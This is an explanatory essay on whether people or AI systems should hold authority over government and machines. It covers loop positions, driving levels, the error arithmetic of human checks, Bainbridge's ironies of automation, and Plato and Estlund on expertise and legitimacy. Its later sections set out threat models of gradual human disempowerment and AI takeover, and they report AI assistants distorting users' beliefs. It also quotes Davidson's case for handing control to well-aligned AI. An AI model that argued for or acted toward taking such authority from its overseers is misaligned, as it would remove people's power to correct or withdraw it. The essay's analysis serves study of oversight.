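# Should people or AI systems hold authority over government and machines?

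## What it means for people to stay in charge

Human control of automated systems concerns which decisions people make, which they hand to machines, and what power they keep to correct a machine afterwards. Psychologists and engineers have worked on this problem since the mid-twentieth century, first in aviation and later in industrial plants, weapons and cars. It has since spread to banks, hospitals and government offices through the use of artificial intelligence (AI), which here means software that learns from data to predict, recommend or act.

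People who want "humans in charge" can want different things. One person wants a driver with hands near the wheel. Another doesn't care who steers, as long as an elected council rather than software sets the speed limit. A driverless car that obeys the council's limit satisfies only the second person.

### Operating tasks and governing decisions

An operating task is a bounded job with an agreed aim. For example, a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, has to drive to an address the passenger chooses, obeying the law and not hitting anybody. The passenger, the company and other people on the road want roughly the same outcome, and most failures are obvious. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the usual vocabulary for automated driving, excludes the choice of destination and of when to travel from the driving task.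 Staff who help a stuck robotaxi remotely do not make those choices either. In one example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on.

A governing decision sets aims, rules or burdens for other people. For example, a benefits agency decides whether a man with a bad back qualifies for disability payments. He and the taxpayers may disagree about how much pain makes a person unable to work. Measuring accuracy can't settle that disagreement, because someone has to choose the standard before anyone can score a ruling against it. The man also has to live with the result because he has only one agency to apply to, whereas a passenger who dislikes one robotaxi company can call another. Legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others, therefore matters for the ruling in a way it does not for the ride,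 and no one gains it just by being good at making rulings.

Both driving and government involve operating tasks and governing decisions. A benefits office has many operating tasks, such as reading payslips and adding up twelve months of income. A city that licenses robotaxis makes governing decisions about which streets they may use and how much delay other drivers must accept for the sake of caution. It is consistent to let machines do operating tasks but not make governing decisions.

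Government decisions also differ in how much they matter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a Canadian directive under which federal institutions score each automated decision system. The score depends on whether people can reverse the system's effects, how long the effects last, how vulnerable the affected people are and what recourse they have. Systems at the highest of the four levels must have a "human in the loop".

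### In, on and over the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" has meant different things in different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and to machine learning, where the person's corrections help train the system. A company can therefore use the phrase truthfully and tell its customers almost nothing. *Humanwashing* (2026) adds that regulation has sometimes made this worse, because a rule that exempts any system with a human role gives firms a reason to claim one without specifying what the human does.

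In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a cleaner test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway, but the person could have changed or stopped it, the person is on the loop. Suppose a program drafts benefits rulings. An officer who must sign each ruling before it takes effect is in the loop. If the rulings go out at midnight unless the officer pulls one, the officer is on the loop. The difference may be a single setting in the software, but when the office is short of staff, claims pile up in the first case and refusals go out unread in the second.

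People over the loop set aims and limits and review overall results, such as refusal rates by month or crashes by city, without looking at individual decisions. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses "human-in-command", a European Union term from 2019, for much the same idea of ultimate authority over a system that acts by itself. Baum and Laux distinguish setting limits in advance from reviewing results afterwards. Both shape later decisions but don't help a claimant whom the program has already refused.

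Finally, a person may be absent. A car brakes too fast in an emergency for anybody to step in, so no one has a position unless someone can adjust when and how hard it brakes. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which decision is meant. Baum and Laux use the same car to show that one driver can hold several positions at once: in the loop for lane changes that need confirmation, on the loop for a route the car picks by default, and over the loop for the sensitivity of the brakes.

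A person in the loop has to spend time on every case. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender whose reviewer gets about 300 proposals a day from an AI agent, including proposals to freeze accounts. That leaves 96 seconds for each over eight hours without a break. They expect a reviewer working at that pace to start rubber-stamping. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. A person on the loop can skip most cases but has to stay alert for the one that matters and needs enough warning to act on it. People over the loop need good records and the authority to change or withdraw the system, and they learn of individual harm late.

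An overseer is a person who checks a machine's decisions and can change or stop them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an overseer needs. The right information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and read it correctly. The overseer then needs the skill, authority and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time left. If one of these is missing, the overseer can be left responsible for harm without the means to prevent it. For example, a benefits officer with full power to replace a program's refusal with another decision can do little if the screen shows only a score. An officer who sees the whole file may still let a bad refusal stand if the office rewards speed.

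Gaube and colleagues also want oversight in layers. Some people would correct single outputs, others would watch the system's behaviour across many cases and could have it retrained, and others would enforce rules and contracts. The upper layers resemble institutional oversight, in which bodies approve, audit or withdraw a whole system.

These positions can change. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated in-the-loop control as today's default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop control as confidence grows. One, discussing the energy industry, talked about how to "incrementally release the human".

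### The driving levels

Carmakers have a standard vocabulary for that release. SAE International sorts driving features into six levels according to who does what.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises throughout |
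| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions and can reach a safe stop alone | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a typical driver could | Rides as a passenger |

Ordinary buyers can get Level 2, or partial automation, in systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. The car keeps its lane and its distance but can recognise and respond to only some events, so the driver must still watch for hazards such as a child behind a parked van. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout, tells owners that they are driving even when their feet are off the pedals and their hands are idle. The feature's design determines the driver's role, not the driver's behaviour, so according to SAE International a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. This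 puts the driver on the loop, with very little time to intervene. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, warns that the monotony of supervising can wear down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

Level 4 is driverless operation, as in robotaxis. The car does all the driving within its "operational design domain", the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which it was built. If a part fails or the car nears the limits of that domain, it must bring itself to a safe state without help, and SAE International allows for a passenger asleep in the driver's seat. A Level 2 feature must release control as soon as the driver asks, whereas a Level 4 system may delay doing so.

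A machine at a higher level can be less sophisticated than one at a lower level. Shuttles on closed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while driving at Level 3 in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder. As of July 2026, IIHS described Level 3 vehicles as very rare and Level 5 vehicles as nonexistent. SAE International calls its levels descriptive rather than normative, so a city can use them to understand what a robotaxi can do without a driver, but not to determine whether to admit it.

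### Four doubts about competence

"AI isn't good enough" can express at least four different worries, and evidence that answers one may leave the others untouched.

The simplest question is whether the system, on average, does ordinary work as well as people do under the same conditions. Answering it requires a human baseline, such as crashes per mile among human drivers in the same cities, or the share of officers' rulings that are upheld after careful review.

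A program can make fewer errors than people overall and still do much worse in rare cases. Suppose a program would decide 99% of 100,000 benefits claims correctly, and human officers 97%. The program would make 1,000 errors and the officers 3,000. But suppose the program's errors include wrongly refusing all 200 claimants who have an illness that appeared in none of its earlier cases. At their usual error rate, the officers would have decided only about six of those 200 claims wrongly.

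Developers may also give a program the wrong aim. If they train it to predict past rulings, it may become excellent at reproducing them, including any stinginess or prejudice in them. Making the program more skilful does not help, because it still aims to match those rulings.

It is also unclear whether people can tell when a system is working badly. US companies must report crashes of self-driving cars to the federal regulator but need not report the miles driven. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate how often the other companies' cars crash. Darapaneni and colleagues built an artificial log for their invented lender, whose AI agent has no record of customers' sex but guesses it from their names. At equal risk, the agent proposed freezes and other adverse actions about six percentage points more often for accounts it took to be women's. The researchers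 had planted this defect to see whether an audit could find it. The audit did, but it had to get the guesses from the agent's logged reasoning because the lender's own records held nothing about sex.

The same doubts about average skill, rare cases and aims apply to people. Human drivers get drunk, drowsy and distracted. An officer may see a rare illness only once in a career and misjudge it, and may care more about the monthly target than about the claimant. The human crash rate is also partly guesswork, because around half of all crashes go unreported. A doubt about the machine is therefore a reason to prefer a person only if the person would do better on that point.

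### Fitts's list and why it aged

The obvious answer is to give people and machines the work each does best. The classic statement of this idea is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US board planning the future of air traffic control. Fitts and nine colleagues wrote that people have sharper senses and are better at recognising things under changing conditions, adapting, making judgements from long memory, and reasoning inductively (forming general principles from many observations). They wrote that machines are faster and more powerful, and better at routine work, computation, short-term storage and doing many things at once. Sixty years later, de Winter and Dodou (2011) found in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that researchers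 still cited the resulting list of eleven statements.

Fitts expected the machine half of the list to become outdated, warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and it did. The report illustrated human perception with how easily people pick out their own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust. A robotaxi now has to recognise cars, and much else, to move at all. Software that learns from data also draws general patterns from masses of examples, which the report described as beyond any machine. *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024) describes how such advances led designers to replace fixed lists with schemes that shift work between person and machine as conditions change.

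A deeper problem with any list of this kind, even a current one, is that it assumes a machine can take over one human task and leave the rest of the system unchanged. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) calls this assumption the substitution myth. A driver who no longer steers has a different job, which is to watch for hours. Fitts saw this danger. The report judged monitoring to be among the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert, and recommended that machines should generally monitor people, rather than the reverse. That advice has held up better than the comparison of strengths, probably because it rests on human limits, which have changed much less than machines have. A list of strengths also covers only skill, so it can suggest whether a person or a machine should add up a claimant's income, but not which of them should have the authority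 to decide what the claimant is owed.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Argument is needed before any data come in to establish when a human check would reduce error, what people lose by a handover they cannot undo, and whether better decisions would give a machine any right to govern, a question AI executives disputed in November 2026. Capability tests can show how well and how consistently a system handles a chosen set of problems. Experiments on people who check machines can isolate whether the checking removes or adds errors. Road records count crashes in real traffic, so they are the most direct evidence on whether a machine should perform one particular operating task. Field studies of officials show how they use a program's advice when they have a full caseload and a manager. Case histories can trace how a failure unfolded and who could have stopped it, but not how common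 such failures are. Opinion surveys measure what the public will accept, and laws record what governments demand, but only the experiments and field studies can show whether a legally required check catches mistakes.

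## When a human check reduces error, and what an irreversible handover costs

The simplest case for handing work to a machine is that whoever makes fewer mistakes should decide. This argument is older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting how patients, students or prisoners would turn out. In the clinical method, a professional makes a judgement from the facts of the case, while in the statistical method, a clerk puts those facts into a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the professional.

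Later work has mostly confirmed this. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) reviewed 136 comparisons on a wide range of subjects and found that the formula almost always did as well as the expert or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of health and behaviour. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the others the two methods were close. These results are better summarised as experts rarely beating formulas than as formulas beating experts, the usual summary. That still matters a good deal, because formulas are much cheaper. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution,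 concluded that the 1954 verdict had held up very well.

The likely reason is that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. A nurse may notice that a patient is limping, while a formula can use that fact only if somebody enters it. But the formula then gives the limp the same weight every time, whereas a nurse's judgment may vary from day to day. Meehl thought people should overrule a formula in one kind of case. For example, a formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he goes most weeks, when you know that he broke his leg yesterday. But professionals tend to see such exceptions where there are none.

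These studies also needed an outcome that both sides would accept as the right answer, such as whether a patient relapsed. A dispute over how much pain should count as disabling has no such outcome.

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that the human brains and committees government already relies on share the opacity, bias and lack of accountability that critics find in machine learning. In a shorter version, The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, they point out that people can hold only a handful of variables in mind at once, get tired, and fall into groupthink. They also cite an estimate that about half of all organisational decisions fail. In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for the body that advises US agencies on procedure, Coglianese writes that the choice is not "algorithms versus a Platonic ideal".

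Even if half of organisational decisions fail, we don't know whether a program would do better. Coglianese and Lai accept this, and want officials to decide case by case whether to use one. They say an agency should first check that it can state its goal precisely and has relevant, up-to-date data, and then test whether the program improves on current practice. Requiring a precise goal rules out quite a lot of governing, since much of politics is an argument about what the goal should be. Their example of a problem machines could relieve is mostly an operating task. In early 2022 the US tax agency had a backlog of as many as 35 million returns from the previous year.

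### When a second look helps

Suppose the machine does make fewer mistakes. A person checking its answers may still help, but can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can add inaccuracies and biases of its own. Simple arithmetic shows when the check is worth having.

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. Let *m* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong. Let *c* be the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of the machine's right answers that the overseer spoils. Then

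final error = *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*w*

The first part is the machine's errors that the overseer misses. The second part is the errors that the overseer adds. Without any check the error rate would be *m*, so the check helps only if

*cm* > (1 − *m*)*w*

In other words, the overseer has to correct more answers than she spoils.

Suppose the program gets 2% of 10,000 claims wrong, and the overseer corrects 30% of its errors but wrongly changes 1% of its correct rulings. She fixes 60 of the 200 errors and adds 98 new ones among the 9,800 correct rulings. That leaves 238 wrong rulings, so the error rate rises from 2% to 2.38%.

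The reviewer leaves 99% of the machine's right answers alone and corrects almost a third of its mistakes. But right answers are 49 times as common as mistakes, so she introduces more errors than she fixes. With this *c* and *w*, her review reduces error only when the machine's error rate is above *w*/(*c* + *w*), or about 3.2%.

| Machine's error rate | Error rate after the check | Change per 10,000 claims |
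|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9% | 210 fewer errors |
| 5% | 4.45% | 55 fewer errors |
| 2% | 2.38% | 38 more errors |
| 0.5% | about 1.35% | about 85 more errors |

So an overseer who was useful when the office bought the program can become a liability after a few upgrades, even if she is as good at her job as before. If the machine is also better than she is, the pair passes the test only if it outperforms each of them working alone. Gaube and colleagues treat this as the most demanding of three aims for oversight. The other two are spotting errors and taking over when the system fails.

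At a machine error rate of 2%, the overseer could pass by getting *w* below about 0.6%. She might do this by overriding only when she can point to a fact the program didn't have, as in the example of the professor's leg. She could also pass by getting *c* above 49%, which would probably take more time per file.

The office could also send her only the doubtful cases. Suppose the 1,000 claims that the program scores as least certain contain 100 of its 200 errors. With the same skill as before, she corrects 30 of those errors and makes 9 correct decisions wrong. Total errors fall to 179, and she has a tenth of the reading to do. This works only if the program tends to give low certainty scores to the claims it gets wrong. It may refuse a claimant whose illness is new to it and score that refusal as very certain, in which case nobody would review the claim.

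The values of *c* and *w* in these examples are invented. Field studies of officials have measured how good real overrides are.

### Unknown, unequal and repeated errors

An office that has just bought a program usually doesn't know its error rate, *m*. Suppose the office thinks there is a 75% chance that the program errs on 1% of claims and a 25% chance that it errs on 12%. With the same overseer, a check would raise the error rate from 1% to 1.69% in the first case and lower it from 12% to 9.28% in the second. The expected error rate falls slightly, from 3.75% to about 3.59%. A check on a new system can therefore be worth having even when it will probably increase errors.

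That reason for checking no longer applies once the office knows *m*. Engstrom and Ho (2019), writing about US agencies, propose that every agency hold back a random set of cases for people to decide by hand, and compare the results with the machine's. A sample of 300 would be enough to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 12%, since the office would expect about 3 errors at the lower rate and 36 at the higher. Telling 2% from 4% would take a much larger sample, because the difference between 6 errors and 12 could easily be due to chance. Officers also make mistakes. If they err on 3% of claims and the program on 1%, officers' errors will cause most of the disagreements, so somebody has to review the disputed files carefully before blaming the software.

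Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In the 2% example the overseer corrects 60 errors and adds 98, so the check still reduces total harm if the errors she removes are, on average, more than about 1.6 times as bad as those she adds. An office can arrange for this by having her review only refusals. Suppose the program refuses 4,000 of the 10,000 claims, 120 of them wrongly. At the same rates, she turns 36 wrong refusals into payments and wrongly pays about 39 people whom the program had correctly refused. The number of errors hardly changes, but a wrong refusal can leave a disabled person without rent money, while a wrong payment costs the treasury some money until the next review. I doubt many people would weigh those equally, though how to weigh them is itself a governing decision.

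It also matters whether the errors arrive together. A country that decides 100,000 claims a year gets about 2,000 wrong rulings every year if its officers each err independently on 2% of their claims. A program that makes no errors in 49 years out of 50, but gets every claim wrong in the fiftieth because of a faulty update, also averages 2,000 a year. But in the bad year 100,000 people need to appeal through a system that can handle a few thousand, and none of them can get a better answer by moving to another town.

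On the other hand, a fault that appears everywhere is easier to find. If ten overseers each have an independent 30% chance of recognising it, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3%. A few careful checkers can therefore help far more than the formula suggests, provided that one of them can raise the alarm and somebody has the power to suspend the program. This requires institutional oversight, because an overseer who only corrects the file on her own desk helps one claimant out of 100,000.

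How much additional checks reduce error depends largely on how independent they are. Ten overseers who read the same misleading summary may all miss the same thing, and a second program trained on the same data may repeat the first one's mistakes. Human officials also make correlated mistakes, because they learn from the same manual and answer to the same targets, but their mistakes are less correlated than those of copies of one program.

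### Ten years with a machine

So far the office could reverse its decision at any time. Suppose instead that a city is deciding whether to let a machine dispatch its ambulances for the next ten years. There is a 90% chance that the machine will save 10 more lives a year than the present staff, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault and will cause 100 more deaths a year.

If the handover is permanent, the expected result over ten years is

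0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 lives

If the city can detect a bad result and undo the handover after one year, a faulty machine costs 100 lives instead of 1,000, and the expected result is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = +80 lives

The machine is the same in both sums. The difference of 90 lives comes entirely from the city's ability to get rid of it.

These numbers are only illustrative, and a small change in them would make the first sum positive. If the chance of a fault were 9% rather than 10%, the permanent handover would save one life on average. The benefit of being able to withdraw is much more robust, and at 9% it would still be worth 81 lives.

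The city needs to both notice the fault and undo the handover, and it could fail at either. Each extra year that the fault goes unnoticed lowers the expected benefit by 10 lives, so the benefit falls to 40 lives if the city notices after five years and to zero if it notices after nine. If the city notices after one year but has only a 50% chance of switching back, the expected benefit is 35 lives. That benefit falls to zero if the chance of switching back is one in nine.

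One reply is that people also die because of caution. Each year the city waits, it gives up a 90% chance of saving 10 lives, or nine expected lives. If a one-year study could reliably reveal the fault before anyone used the machine, the expected benefit would be 81 lives, about the same as from the reversible trial. If the study took five years, it would be 45. If the city refused the machine, it would be zero, and nobody could identify the people who died as a result. The tax backlog is a less deadly example of harm from delay. I think this reply succeeds against anyone who uses reversibility as a reason to keep machines out altogether. Reversibility is actually a reason to try them early in a form the city can end, particularly as some faults will show up only in real use.

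Another reply is that people also lock in bad practice without software. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape public policy and attitudes. A program can be easier to correct, since one update changes what happens in every ambulance station overnight, whereas retraining 500 dispatchers could take months. Reversing an arrangement, whether people or software run it, depends on whether a working alternative still exists and whether someone has both the power and the motive to switch to it.

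*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar test to humanity as a whole. Surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. They could still hold formal authority after losing both. The city's contract might let it cancel on thirty days' notice, but that right is of little use if the city dismissed its dispatchers six years ago.

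### The ironies of automation

Keeping the dispatchers on the payroll might not be enough either. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing mainly about industrial plants, explained why people who supervise a machine gradually lose the ability to replace it. She observed that designers often see the human operator as unreliable and try to automate as much as they can. They leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

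Taking over requires physical skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots again. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a problem comes from the original fault or from the attempt to fix it. Yet when an operator has to take over, the machine is usually in an unusual state that calls for more skill than normal.

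Taking over also requires two kinds of knowledge. Operators need to know how the plant behaves, which they learn by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. They also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over at once doesn't have that time. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills.

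Watching, the other half of the job, is no easier. Even highly motivated people can stay visually attentive for only about half an hour when very little is happening. This suggests that *c* in the formula is not a fixed number. The rarer the machine's errors become, the smaller the share of them the overseer is likely to catch, so the check gets worse as well as less necessary as the machine improves. Bainbridge also saw a logical problem. If managers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no clear standard for judging its decisions. She called this "an impossible task".

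A good control system can also hide a fault. For example, it can compensate for a slow leak by opening a valve a little further each hour, so the readings look normal until the valve is fully open. In the ambulance example, the city would take longer to notice a fault, and the loss of skill would reduce its chance of switching back. Both conditions behind the +80 weaken the longer the machine runs well.

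Bainbridge still saw a place for automation, but suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators if that seemed absurd. She wanted alarms, if necessary alarms on the alarms, and machines that fail obviously rather than gracefully. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Where a failure unfolds in seconds, the response must also be automatic, and if nobody can make it reliable and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. She admitted that simulators can't reproduce faults no one has thought of. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training because they hardly ever need a person to step in.

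I think many lost skills don't matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, gives the example of navigating by the stars, which most of us are happy to have swapped for GPS. Similarly, a driverless car that can always bring itself to a safe stop doesn't need a passenger who can drive. But people need to keep the skills for work that can't safely stop. If a benefits office stops ruling on claims, claimants go without food, so the office needs people who can still do the work.

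Engstrom and Ho's random sample would help here, although they propose it for a different purpose. An office that decides 5% of its claims by hand learns how well the program is doing and keeps some officers in practice. But if the office handles 100,000 claims a year, and officers err on 4% of them and the program on 2%, deciding 5,000 by hand leads to about 100 extra wrong rulings. Those 100 claimants are in effect harmed by a check that protects everyone else, and it would be decent to give them a quick appeal.

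### Gradual disempowerment

Bainbridge was concerned with a single control room. Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about whole societies, which they call gradual disempowerment. People hand over one job after another to AI, usually for good reasons, and eventually find that they can't change course. Unlike most scenarios of AI catastrophe, theirs involves no sudden takeover by machines that want power.

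Governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think another reason is that these systems can't run without human beings. A government needs taxpayers, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. It needs clerks and judges, who can bend a stupid rule. Even dictators need people to staff the secret police. We tend not to notice this dependence because no society has ever been without it.

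If machines do most of the work and a state lives on taxes from AI companies, it no longer depends on its citizens and has less reason to care whether they are productive or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the "rentier states" that live on oil revenue, which tax their citizens little and listen to them less. Elections might carry on as before, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. Oversight boards would need more AI to understand what they were overseeing.

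One reason people might not stop this is competition. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to a firm that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from other countries. Another reason is that a remedy in one part of society can put more strain on another. If the government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, that makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them. Jan Kulveit, in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), complains that critics keep moving the problem around like this. Economists say the state will regulate, political scientists say culture will restrain the state, and each group assumes that the system they are relying on will still work.

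Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. They suggest measuring it, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a limit grows with the wealth it sacrifices. They also say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

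The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asks when humans were ever in control. He adds that any individual is already helpless against a society that combined against him, but that this rarely happens because people don't collude that well. He sees no reason to think AIs would collude better, and expects checks and balances to last. His point about collusion seems to me to partly miss the argument for gradual disempowerment, which is that humans could lose control without anyone colluding. Oil states, for example, did not arise through collusion. His question about control is harder to answer. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* takes it further, objecting that the argument relies on today's institutions being responsive enough to correct themselves. If they aren't, people have less control to lose, though there is also less reason to hope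 that the institutions would detect the loss.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a sociological objection to these scenarios. In them, he says, every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real people form movements and fight back, and a change this large would probably provoke serious conflict. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth. It is a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because Kulveit and colleagues claim that AI would make protest easier to predict and suppress.

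The most detailed objections come from the researcher Tom Davidson in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that even if nobody earns a wage, people will still own the machines and receive the income from them. The leaders of a few states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and these leaders would be few enough to strike a deal. So he expects a small group of people to end up with power unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they have aims their makers didn't intend. He thinks it is about ten times less likely that all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI than that a small group ends up with it.

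Ownership may not be so secure. Property depends on a state that will enforce it, and a pensioner whose savings vanish has no wage to fall back on. People who hold formal power can also gradually lose control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. The British monarchy is a doubtful example of gradual loss, though, because Charles I was overthrown and executed.

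But even if Davidson is right, it makes little difference to a claimant whom the program has refused whether a few hundred executives and ministers could change it or nobody could. His objection matters a great deal for the question of human extinction, but less for whether ordinary citizens could undo a handover.

Davidson also thinks that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. Like the ambulance example, this assumes that somebody notices. There is a little evidence on this from individual users. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, for signs that users might end up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given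 feedback, moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users may have changed. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Private chats are very different from tax policy, and the study mainly measured the potential for harm, but it suggests that a city or ministry shouldn't rely on complaints to detect a handover that is going badly.

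Finally, Davidson asks whether handing over control would be bad at all. People are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and he thinks that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. If we knew that a system was well aligned, the calculations above would support him, because there would be no 10% chance of disaster and people would die for every year we delayed. But we would usually have to infer alignment from the system's record, and a system with a hidden fault can also have a clean record until the fault shows. Keeping the power to withdraw means accepting something like the 100 extra wrong rulings in the benefits office, which seems worthwhile while we are in doubt. Even if the doubt went away, we would still have to ask whether the AI's authority was legitimate.

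## Whether better decisions give a right to govern

Suppose everyone agreed that an AI system would govern better than any parliament. The oldest argument for putting it in charge is in Plato's *Republic*, written in Athens around 375 BC. Plato describes a ship whose owner is big and strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has studied navigation and they all deny that anyone can teach it. They drug the owner, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They dismiss the one man who understands the winds and stars as a useless stargazer.

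The owner stands for the people of a democracy and the sailors for its politicians. Plato argues that governing takes knowledge, that few people have it, and that a city is better off if those few rule. He didn't think cleverness was enough, so his rulers train and serve in lesser posts until they are fifty, and they own almost nothing so that they can't enrich themselves. An AI system might meet that last condition more easily than a person, since it has no children to provide for, but the company that owns it could still use its authority to enrich shareholders.

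The comparison is incomplete because a navigator knows how to reach a port, but the owner chooses which port. Navigation is an operating task, while choosing the port is closer to governing. Plato answered that a true philosopher also knows what is good, and therefore where the ship should go. Many people doubt that anybody has such knowledge, but the philosopher David Estlund's reply to Plato works even if somebody does.

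### Why an expert is not a boss

Estlund calls rule by those who know "epistocracy". John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), sets out the argument for it that Estlund attacks:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure led to them, and we should judge procedures partly by whether they reach the better ones.
2. In any society, some people are better than the rest at knowing which outcomes those are.
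3. If there are such people, a procedure is more likely to be legitimate if they have all or most of the power.
4. So political decisions are more likely to be legitimate if the people who know best make them.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund grants that some outcomes are better and that some people know more about them. He denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may be right that your diet is killing you, but this doesn't entitle her to decide what you eat.

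Estlund thinks that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept, and that no claim about who is wise enough to rule will pass this test. If only graduates could vote, for example, they might share some bias that did more harm than their education did good. Other citizens could reasonably suspect this even if they couldn't prove it. Plato seems to have seen the difficulty, because he proposes teaching the citizens of his ideal city a myth that the gods mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule.

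Competence may still matter. A coin toss gives everybody an equal chance of getting the law they want, but few people think we should make laws that way. Estlund argues that democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, and that people can accept this without ranking their fellow citizens by competence.

If Estlund is right, the agency can't tell the man with a bad back that he must accept the benefits program's ruling simply because the program is right 99% of the time. It could tell him that an elected legislature assigned these rulings to the program and can take them away. That is also the only answer it could give about a human officer, whose authority never came from being wiser than other people. So Estlund's reply defeats the claim that a machine should have power because it is accurate, but leaves open whether a machine could get power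 the way officials do.

The reply is in some ways weaker against machines than against graduates. Rule by graduates is insulting partly because it places some citizens below their neighbours, and rule by a machine that outperforms everybody doesn't do that. Auditors can also test a program for bias by running 10,000 files through it twice, changing only the claimants' sex, and they can't test an electorate this way. But such an audit needs an agreed standard of fair treatment, which may itself be biased. And the people who train the machine are a small group of citizens with much more influence than the rest of us.

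### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

Danaher models a second argument on Estlund's. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit what the people involved can do. Officials adopt one fast and accurate program after another, and end up with decisions that nobody can understand. As with gradual disempowerment, this can happen without any machine seizing power.

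He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. People traditionally shelved similar things together, such as books with books. Amazon's software saves space by putting each item wherever there is room and tracking it by barcode. Very different products end up side by side, so workers can't find anything unless the software plots a route, even though they know what the system is for.

The argument is that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it limits both.

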